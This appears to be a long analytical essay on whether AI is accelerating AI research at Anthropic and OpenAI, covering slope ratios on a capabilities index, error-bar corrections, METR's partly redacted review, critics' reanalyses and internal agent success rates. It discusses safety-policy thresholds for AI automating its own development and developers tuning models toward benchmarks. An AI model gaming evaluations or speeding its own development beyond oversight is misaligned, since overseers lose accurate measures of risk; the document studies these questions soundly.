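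Anthropic calculated the slope ratio from frontier models only, using each model's best-scoring configuration. Choosing the best configuration favours scores raised by chance, as does plotting only record-setting models. If newer models have more thinking-time settings, chance will tend to raise their best scores more, which steepens the line.

### A ratio between 1.86 and 4.3

Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the result, gives the slopes for the lowest and highest ratios.

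| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the second ratio's breakpoint, the later part of the series contains only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released 61 days apart. Taken literally, the ratio means that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in those two months. But an error of one point in the gap between the two scores changes the later slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reads the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 and 161. That gap of 8 points would give a slope of 48 points a year and a ratio of about 3, so a difference of a few points determines whether the rate of progress tripled or quadrupled.

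The ratio ranges from 1.86 to 4.3 depending on the breakpoint, but this range is not a confidence interval. All three ratios use the same Mythos Preview score, so if that score was a few points too high, all three were too high.

Anthropic checked the ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models, and described it as relatively stable. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to test whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears, perhaps because developers have not yet written tests hard enough to place it properly. Both are the right checks to run, but Anthropic published no numbers from either. It also sounds less confident in its conclusion, where it says that the size of the bend varied significantly when it changed the data or the method.

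Anthropic worried most about the selection of benchmarks, because a different reasonable list could have made Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the benchmarks that its staff regularly track, which at least avoids picking them to suit the result, but staff presumably track the skills they are trying to improve. Anthropic also introduced the slope ratio in the same document as the model that changed the trend's slope, so readers could not know whether it would have published the measure if the slope had stayed the same.

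### Why the error bars are probably too short

Anthropic's chart shows a 95% interval around each model's score. Anthropic computed the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the results. Anthropic called the interval for Mythos Preview "quite large", but the real uncertainty is probably at least twice as large.

The reason is that subsamples of 80% overlap heavily. Any two of them share most of their benchmarks, so they give similar scores even when the full list is a poor guide to the model's ability. To see by how much this shrinks the interval, suppose that a model's score is simply the average of what $B$ independent benchmarks imply about its capability, and that these implied values have variance $s^2$. The variance of the score is then $s^2/B$. If Anthropic draws $k$ of the benchmarks without replacement,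 the average of the subsample varies around the full score with variance

$$\frac{s^2}{k}\left(1-\frac{k}{B}\right).$$

The bracket corrects for drawing from a finite list. When $k = B$, every subsample is the whole list and the variance is zero. With $k = 0.8B$, the expression becomes

$$\frac{s^2}{0.8B}\times 0.2 = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{s^2}{B}.$$

The refits therefore have a quarter of the variance they should have, so their standard error is half what it should be. For example, with 200 benchmarks whose implied values have a standard deviation of 15 points, the true 95% interval is ±2.1 points, but the middle 95% of the refits spans only ±1.0.

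A well-known method, the delete-$d$ jackknife, makes this correction by multiplying the variance of the refits by $(B-d)/d$, where $d$ is the number of the $B$ benchmarks left out. That factor is 4 here. Anthropic doesn't mention this step in its description of its error bars. If Anthropic instead drew the benchmarks with replacement, so that one could appear several times in a refit, the intervals would be about 12% too wide. But "subsample" usually means drawing without replacement.

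Doubling the bars would still leave some uncertainty out:

- Related benchmarks are not independent. If they came in families of five with a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would grow by a further factor of 1.7, and the bars would need to be about 3.5 times as long.
- The refits reuse the recorded scores and never redraw the items within a benchmark. Item noise gets in only indirectly, by making benchmarks disagree with each other, and this works badly when only a few benchmarks are hard enough to inform a model's score.
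- Every subsample comes from Anthropic's own list, so the spread says nothing about what a different list would have shown.

Anthropic gave no interval at all for the slope ratio, although it could have calculated the ratio in each of the 100 refits.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

The safety policy's threshold was a dramatic acceleration in progress caused by AI. A bend in the index was not enough to cross it, because hiring or more computing power could also speed up progress. (At the time, a model could also cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.) Anthropic gave four reasons why the bend did not mean that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

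Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify. They said they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic conceded that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the advances are secret.

It also pointed out that the index is backward-looking. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend couldn't show what Mythos Preview itself would contribute. This is correct but not very reassuring, because it means the April index could not have detected the danger the threshold describes until later models arrived.

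The third reason was Anthropic's estimate that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI (a geometric mean of widely spread answers), but research also needs computing power for experiments. Anthropic estimated that doubling the speed of progress would take a productivity uplift about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If the speed of progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, that power is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

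Anthropic followed up on several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. It found that each contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than people first thought.

Other evidence came from very small samples. In a survey of 18 staff, one (6%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 1% to 26%) thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was an even chance that it could after three months of work on its software. An outside partner tested an early version of the model on an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6.

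Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### Opus 4.7 returns to the old line

The first new evidence came from the model card for Claude Opus 4.7, in which Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6. The line rose 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, within the normal scatter. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

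Whether the 5.8-point gap is more than chance depends on how closely the eight models follow their trend line. If their releases were spread evenly over about two years, a new model's gap from the line would have to exceed roughly three times the typical scatter to be statistically significant at the usual level, so 5.8 points would be significant if the scatter were below about 2 points. Anthropic describes the historical trend as steady, which suggests the scatter was small enough. However, the wide error bar on Mythos Preview's own score weakens the case that the gap is more than chance.

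Opus 4.7 made a one-off jump look more likely than a new slope, since generally faster research at Anthropic should have improved the next Opus model too. But Opus and Mythos are separate model families, and a company may well put its best methods into one family first. The official slope ratio counts only frontier models, and Opus 4.7 did not qualify because it scored below Mythos Preview. The ratio therefore left out the one new result that pointed to slower progress.

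In April, the slope fitted to models up to Opus 4.6 was 15.7 points a year, but in the Opus 4.7 card it was 13.6, presumably because Anthropic had refitted the index with different data. A later slope of 29 points a year would be 1.85 times the first figure and 2.13 times the second, so a routine refit can move the ratio from below 2 to above it.

The summer's models did not settle whether there had been a jump or a change to a steeper slope. Claude Opus 5, in July, was above the historical line and level with Claude Mythos 5, which fits either a steeper slope or a jump that had spread to the Opus family. In August, Anthropic disclosed results for an unreleased model it called Model 2. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, Model 2 was 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the index, about a month of progress, and Anthropic saw no jump like the one from Opus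 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The commentary says the index probably understated Model 2, because Anthropic built the model for internal use and may not have trained it in a broad range of skills. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored far above Mythos Preview's 54.8%.

By autumn, Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up were rising. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic estimated at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

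### What METR could see

METR had reviewed Anthropic's models before, on narrower terms. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic gave the reviewers scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and ten working days of access to the model. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it.

The assessment METR published on 5 November went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for analysing data. Lorica's *AI Is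 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. The comparison included unreleased models, which gave METR several data points that no outsider had seen.

| Estimate of the change in pace | Result |
|---|---|
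| Slope ratio on the AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% interval for that ratio | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across different choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Slope ratio with all developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The lower end of the 95% interval is 1.5, well above 1, so if METR's main analysis of the index is right, Anthropic's models have been improving faster. Other choices of analysis give estimates as low as 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. The interval does not reach that low because it leaves out the possibility that the analyst chose the wrong method. METR's overall range of 1.3 to 3 accounts for more of the uncertainty, but METR set it by judgement rather than calculation.

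The figure of 1.4 for all developers is the hardest to reconcile with a doubling. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the second case, other developers' scores would partly reflect tuning, and Anthropic's own series would be the better guide.

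METR's overall judgement also rests on evidence it could not publish. Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR reports that it could share its broadest conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

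### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and criticised one statement in it. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic added that the overall speedup might plausibly be above two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

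In Anthropic's defence, its central estimate was below two and the company leaned towards a lower figure, so the published wording was a fair summary of its best guess, though it conveyed the uncertainty poorly. No measurement described so far is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's interval, which used a few more months of data, is more than forty times as wide as that difference. Anthropic had found that it couldn't tell whether the acceleration was below the threshold, but a reader of the August report would have concluded that the company had measured it and found that it was.

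The wording mattered because Anthropic had revised the threshold in July. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions in the new version. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. "Expect" and "plausibly" make the threshold easier to cross than one that requires a measured doubling with a proven cause.

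In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, believes that Anthropic has crossed it. In early November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it might cross the threshold imminently. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

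The index could not show whether Anthropic was above or below the threshold, because its interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8.

### Critics redraw the chart

METR's chart showed individual models, with unreleased ones under names such as Model 3 and Model 4, so readers could draw other trend lines through the same points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw the chart with no trend lines, with public models only, with Opus models only, and with each period's largest family of models.

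One version allowed both a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope after it, and it matched the data quite well with a slope 1.63 times the old one. The ratio was 1.69 if the new slope started ten weeks after Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview, to give them time to make use of it. Allowing for a jump therefore lowered dprkay's estimate of the lasting slope from nearly double the old one to about two thirds steeper.

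The table below shows why the two accounts are hard to separate. It gives how many points above the old line a frontier model would be expected to score, assuming the old line rises 15 points a year.

| Account | April 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 | April 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump of 5.8 points at Mythos Preview, old slope afterwards | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| The same jump, then a slope 1.63 times as steep | 5.8 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 15.3 |
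| No jump, 29 points a year from October 2025 | 7.0 | 10.5 | 14.0 | 21.0 |

In April, all three accounts predict almost the same score for Mythos Preview. By July they differ by at most 5 points, which is small compared with the error bars. By October, the predictions for a pure jump and a steeper slope are 8 points apart, but the second and third accounts still differ by only 3.5 points.

Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the latest of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay agrees that the data count against a jump alone, but finds it hard to believe there was no jump at all, because Mythos Preview was so much better than Opus 4.7.

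The slope also depends on the family of models. When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the recent slope rose to 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two slopes cannot both last, because the Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay suggests that this is partly because the Opus models were catching up by learning from Mythos. If so, part of any speed-up in the Opus series would be temporary. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double only recently, but dprkay warns that the pattern may be noise that happens to match what people expected.

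### Did Anthropic just speed up later than OpenAI?

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), nostalgebraist makes a different criticism in a comment on METR's findings, accepting the new slope but questioning its cause.

In the public ECI, nostalgebraist looked at each company separately and found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rates of improvement had roughly doubled once. OpenAI's increase accounts for the 2024 acceleration, and its models then led the field. Anthropic's rate did not change in 2024 but roughly doubled in late 2025, an increase that is visible in the public index without private benchmarks or unreleased models.

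The usual explanation for OpenAI's acceleration is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Nobody attributed it to AI agents helping with research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may simply have started to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

This would also explain the figure of 1.4. If other developers had already sped up in 2024, the industry as a whole was already progressing quickly for most of METR's baseline period, so adding their models would raise the earlier slope and lower the ratio. But the data are sparse, and nostalgebraist offers the idea as a question that METR's report leaves open.

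METR agrees that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but disagrees about why the faster pace has continued. It guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls the figure substantially uncertain. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted more than a year after 2024, so a sustained faster pace is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause. METR would need other evidence to support its figure, and Cotra notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

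### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

Outsiders can at least check whether the proposed size of the effect is plausible. Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of capability progress. Capability depends on training compute and on methods, so if compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast as they usually do. Better methods come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. It has to rise further as researchers use up the easier ideas, and Cotra settles on a very uncertain figure of about ten times.

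Anthropic's staff informally report that internal models make them about 12 times as productive. By Cotra's figure, that uplift slightly more than doubles the pace of progress. By Anthropic's own April estimate, that a doubling would take an uplift of about 40, it speeds progress up by a factor of only about 1.6. Whether the staff reports support a doubling therefore depends on how one converts productivity into progress. The reports are also weak evidence, since people are estimating how long they would have taken without a tool they use every day.

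Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but companies also use computing power to run experiments. A company whose researchers suddenly produce many more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

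$$\text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}.$$

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour gets 55% of the credit. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives AI a share of about 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that it falls below half. But if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, AI also indirectly caused the part credited to computing power. Tadepalli's division is more useful for predicting the effects of a chip shortage. For Anthropic's threshold, it weakens the case that AI is the main cause but does not eliminate it.

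Hiring may also have contributed. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Another favoured an explanation that did not involve AI, but Anthropic redacted the explanation.

### What readers can check for themselves

The acceleration of Anthropic's models since late 2025 is the best supported of these claims, because it appears in both the public ECI and Anthropic's private version. Public evidence does not settle how large the acceleration is. Ratios of 1.4 and 1.9 are both defensible, and preferring the higher one requires METR's unpublished evidence.

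The claim that the slope changed, rather than the index jumping once with Mythos Preview, depends on a handful of unreleased models. Readers can see where METR plotted them but cannot test them or look up the benchmarks behind their scores. METR's involvement makes it much less likely that Anthropic picked favourable points. Anthropic also had little reason to exaggerate, since a higher ratio brings it closer to its own threshold, although a company selling shares may welcome the appearance of fast progress. The claim will become easier to check as more models reach the public. As the table above shows, a new frontier model in April 2027 would be about 6 points above the old line if there was only a jump, and 21 points above it if the slope is 29 points a year.

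A trend line shows only how fast capability rose, so adding more public models will not show how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the interviews, compute figures and internal usage data that could help explain the cause.

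## Do rising scores mean better performance in real work?

METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anyone who applies that figure to research as a whole is assuming that improvement on less well-specified work has sped up too. A confidence interval can't justify this assumption, because it covers only the variation between sets of similar tasks.

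Suppose 40% of a company's research consists of tasks with a clear right answer, and the other 60% depends on judgment. Models improve by 20 points a year on the first kind and 5 on the second, so their average improvement across all the work is 11 points a year. An evaluation set made only of tasks with right answers would show an improvement of about 20 points a year. Adding thousands of similar items would narrow the confidence interval around 20, but the true figure of 11 would still be outside it.

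### Why test items differ from real work

METR designs its time-horizon tasks to be self-contained and well specified, with clear criteria for success. Automatic grading and fair comparisons with people who have never seen the project require those criteria, but real research tasks often lack them.

Tasks that a program can check are the easiest to put in an evaluation set, and they are also convenient to train on. Developers therefore tend to improve their models fastest on these kinds of task, even if they never train on the evaluation set itself. *How to game the METR plot* points out that OpenAI has openly targeted cybersecurity contests and machine-learning engineering in training its Codex models, probably for commercial reasons. Most of the 1.5- to 3.5-hour tasks in HCAST, one of METR's sources of tasks, test those two skills.

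Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that capability benchmarks may not reflect how much of their AI research companies have automated. There is some evidence against the explanation based on easy checking, though. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked at which METR tasks were harder or easier for four recent models than the tasks' length would predict. It tested whether features such as how easily a program can check the exact score, and how close the task is to the training data, could explain the differences. In the first results, these features did not seem to explain them well. But nearly all of METR's tasks are easy to check, so comparing them is a weak test of what happens when checking is hard.

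### METR's tests of judgment

When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern inside AI companies, where agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were much weaker at strategic judgment.

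Kinniment and colleagues added tests of judgment to METR's November update. In one, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results are good evidence that skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over fully, but much weaker evidence of how fast models are improving. The count of useful designs can stay at zero while the designs get much better. It can also be zero by chance, since a model that produces a useful design 14% of the time would produce none in a batch of 20 about 5% of the time. The researchers' average scores would show a trend better than the count would, especially if the researchers also scored human designs without knowing which designs were human.

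### What happens to tasks inside OpenAI

A developer can also measure performance on the work its staff give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes using an AI classifier to judge whether an agent succeeded at a researcher's request. OpenAI groups the requests by how long a person would probably have taken and leaves out those with uncertain outcomes.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) compares March with October using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

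| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Performance in real work rose a lot while benchmark scores were also rising. It is less clear how much of the rise came from better models. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. They may give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which could lower the figures, or delegate only what they have learned agents do well, which could raise them.

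Success rates vary widely by type of task. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If a team's requests shifted from an even split between these two types to 70% monitoring, its success rate would rise from 52% to 63% with no change in the agents. Monitoring's share would have to grow by 43 points to produce the whole 23-point rise in the shorter band. That seems too large a shift to be the full explanation, though OpenAI's real mix has many more than two types of task.

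Success rates also depend on whether tasks completed with human help count. OpenAI's September report found that more than half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention, so the success rate in that band is more than twice as high when those tasks are included. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents can meet that description and still fail most long tasks without human intervention.

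### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. Naam compares these forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon (dated 13 October 2026 in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*), using 80% horizons rather than the usual 50%.

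| Source of the forecast horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of the matching models, converted to METR horizons | 33 | 41 |
| The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of rapid AI progress | 111 | 114 |
| Best index score on 1 September, converted to a METR horizon | 133 | 177 |

The last row's forecast horizon is 26.7 hours, so the internal horizons must be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure can be checked roughly against the success rates above. If each band is treated as a single length, at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours), METR's logistic curve through the two October rates reaches 80% at about 16 minutes. That is close to Naam's 12 minutes, given how sensitive the estimate is. If agents had succeeded at 37% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the curve would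 reach 80% at less than 10 minutes. The Google figure depends on Naam's reading of the model card.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Applying the same rough method to March and October supports this claim at 80% success but not at 50%.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
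|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

METR's 50% horizons have recently doubled about every four months. By this measure, OpenAI's agents are improving at real tasks almost as fast as METR's chart suggests, but from a much lower level. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's suite is about 18 times the 2.2 hours here. Both of these horizons come from extending a curve beyond the two bands it was drawn through, so they're only rough estimates. The 80% horizons require extending it much further.

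### Three objections to the ratios

One of the three objections in Naam's addendum is that the Epoch Capabilities Index may be the wrong way to relate the benchmarks to real work. The horizons in Naam's first and last rows are converted from index scores, and a 5-point error in a score roughly doubles the horizon, and therefore the ratio. A measured horizon provides a check on these ratios. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon of 40 hours implies an 80% horizon of about 8 hours, if success falls with task length as in the earlier example of METR's method. That is 40 times Naam's 12 minutes, which is close to the ratio of 33 for matching models but far below 133, so the largest ratios probably come in large part from the conversion.

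OpenAI's and Google's internal data would understate what the best agents can do if Anthropic were far ahead, but public scores make this an unlikely explanation for a 33-fold gap. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 was only 1.4 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to a horizon about a fifth longer. Anthropic's unreleased models could be further ahead, but its internal data are hard to compare. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. This share is partly based on Claude's own ratings and can't be converted into a success rate.

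The third objection, that some real tasks are impossible as posed, weakens the claim of a widening gap the most. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or to use data it can't open. Evaluators try to remove such tasks from benchmarks, but a record of real requests still includes them. These tasks cap the success rate, so even a perfect agent might never reach 80%. The next table shows OpenAI's success rates divided by the share of tasks that were possible, with the 80% horizon recalculated for those tasks.

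| Share of tasks assumed impossible | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 17 minutes | 34 minutes | 7 months |
| 30% | 25 minutes | 77 minutes | 4 months |

If 30% of the tasks were impossible, agents improved on the rest about as fast as on METR's suite. Nobody has published the real share. Agents completed 79% of the monitoring tasks, so at most 21% of those can have been impossible, but the share could be higher for other work. Even if 30% were impossible, a gap in level would remain. Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to about 16 if 15% of the tasks were impossible, and to about 7 if 30% were.

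Naam is therefore right that a METR horizon is a poor guide to how long an agent can work unattended on a real project. But the data don't show that real progress is much slower. Agents with a short 80% horizon can still be useful, because researchers can check results and try again. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' research judgment, which fits METR's results.

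### Do evaluation sets predict results on other tasks?

A test's predictive validity is how well it predicts performance on other tasks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 65 models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. The researchers repeatedly split the models at random into 55 for training and 10 for testing.

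The training models' answers showed how hard each item was and which abilities it drew on. A program then gave each test model a few items, choosing them one at a time to be as informative as possible. The method used the model's answers to estimate its abilities and predict its scores on tasks it had not attempted. After 16 items, the predictions for 112 such tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average.

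A few well-chosen items can place a model quite accurately if plenty of data already exist on similar models. But using 128 items lowered the average error only to just under 6 points. Sampling error alone would have shrunk by nearly two thirds with eight times as many items, so most of the remaining error had other causes. Part of it was noise in the scores being predicted, which were themselves based on 128 items per task, and part was probably real differences between tasks that general ability doesn't explain.

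The results also provide little evidence about new kinds of model. The main analysis left out reasoning models, though a preliminary analysis suggested that the findings apply to them too. Because the splits were random, the training data usually included models from the same period as the test models, whereas a forecaster has to predict the next generation. The 112 tasks were also benchmark tasks, so predicting performance on them well doesn't show that an evaluation set predicts performance in real work.

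*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) examined benchmarks meant to be closer to real work. It used a public leaderboard's scores for 421 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools. The main tests used only the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12.

Zhu asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something that general test scores miss, and the results of two standard tests conflicted. The structural test checks for a group of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together beyond what general ability explains, and it showed no separate economic ability. The predictive test involved hiding each economic benchmark in turn and predicting its scores from the other eleven. Describing each model by three underlying abilities gave better predictions than using one.

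The improvement was small, reducing the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) on a scale where always guessing the average gives an error of about 1. It also reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well. The two results are compatible because using three abilities also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks. A single index seems to lose some information about every kind of task, not just economic ones.

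Zhu's results also show why testing validity with models from different years can mislead. Release date accounted for half of the variation in the main ability. Newer models are better at almost everything, so any two measures that rise over time will be correlated, even if a higher score on one doesn't predict a higher score on the other among models released in the same month. A developer's private set could therefore track its staff's productivity closely for two years and still predict it no better than the models' release dates do.

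### Forecasting real outcomes in advance

A developer can check whether its evaluation set gives useful information about real work by using the scores to predict a real outcome, such as the share of delegated 2-to-4-hour tasks that agents complete without help. Suppose that, over the last six models, each 10-point gain on the set came with a 6-point gain in that share. If a new model scores 12 points higher than the last one, the developer predicts that the share will rise by about 7 points and records the prediction before its researchers start using the model.

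The developer also writes down a second prediction that ignores the set and extends the past trend in the outcome. If the prediction based on the set is no closer to the actual outcome over several releases, the set adds nothing to the trend. Being closer on one release proves little, but a developer that releases a model every month or two would have a useful record within a year.

An outcome can be compared over time only if it means the same thing each time. OpenAI's researchers now post fewer requests for help in an internal support channel, and one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting. No benchmark would capture these changes, but better documentation or a new support tool could cause them as well as better models. For delegated tasks, the main danger is that researchers give a new model different work from the old one. The developer can avoid this by assigning incoming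 tasks at random to the old or new model. People who don't know which model did the work can then judge a sample of the results.

With about 65 tasks per model, an evaluation would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference as large as 23% versus 46%. Detecting a 7-point gain near 50% would take about 800 tasks per model. That is a very large number for experts to write, but researchers who delegate work to agents every day already produce such tasks as part of their work.

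## What should a developer publish with a trend claim?

An outside forecaster can use a trend claim only if the developer publishes enough information to estimate the claim's errors. Little of that information is secret, and most of it is already in the developer's records. For example, publishing the number of items in a set would reveal nothing about their content, yet Anthropic's cards omit it for "Internal suite 2".

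### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a public database that gives readers the information they need to interpret each test score. They chose what to report based on 52 papers about evaluation practice and interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. The database identifies each score by a full path instead of just a benchmark name. For example, it lists GPT-5's score of 0.994 on MATH as accuracy on the advanced problems in a version called MATH-500, as listed by Artificial Analysis.

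Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric in the public record, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, usually the temperature or the limit on output tokens. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none. The developers' figure may be too low, because Reuel and colleagues collect results from evaluation software, leaderboards and volunteers, and could miss a token limit that a developer mentions only in the text of a system card.

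The database also flags cases where two sources' scores for the same model differ by more than 5%, regardless of the number of items. Suppose two organisations each run the same model once on the same items under identical conditions, and it scores about 50%. If half of the variance comes from randomness in the answers, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about 7% of the time on 300 items and more than 40% of the time on 41 items. Chance alone would therefore often trigger the flag on a set as small as OpenAI's 41 research bugs.

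Evaluation Cards describe individual scores, so they cover only part of what a trend claim needs. Decisions that evaluators make before a test, such as how they will analyse the results, belong in a separate preregistered plan that a card can link to. None of the 635 benchmarks in the database had such a link.

### An audit of the evidence behind forecasts

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) tried to forecast AI milestones from public data and concluded that the data could not support a forecast. Costa audited 62 models released up to August 2026, 27 closed and 35 with open weights. The plan was to relate the computing power used to train each model to its METR time horizon, but only seven models had both figures. None of the open-weights models had a time horizon, and developers had disclosed too little to estimate training compute for 19 of the closed models,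 including all those from 2026.

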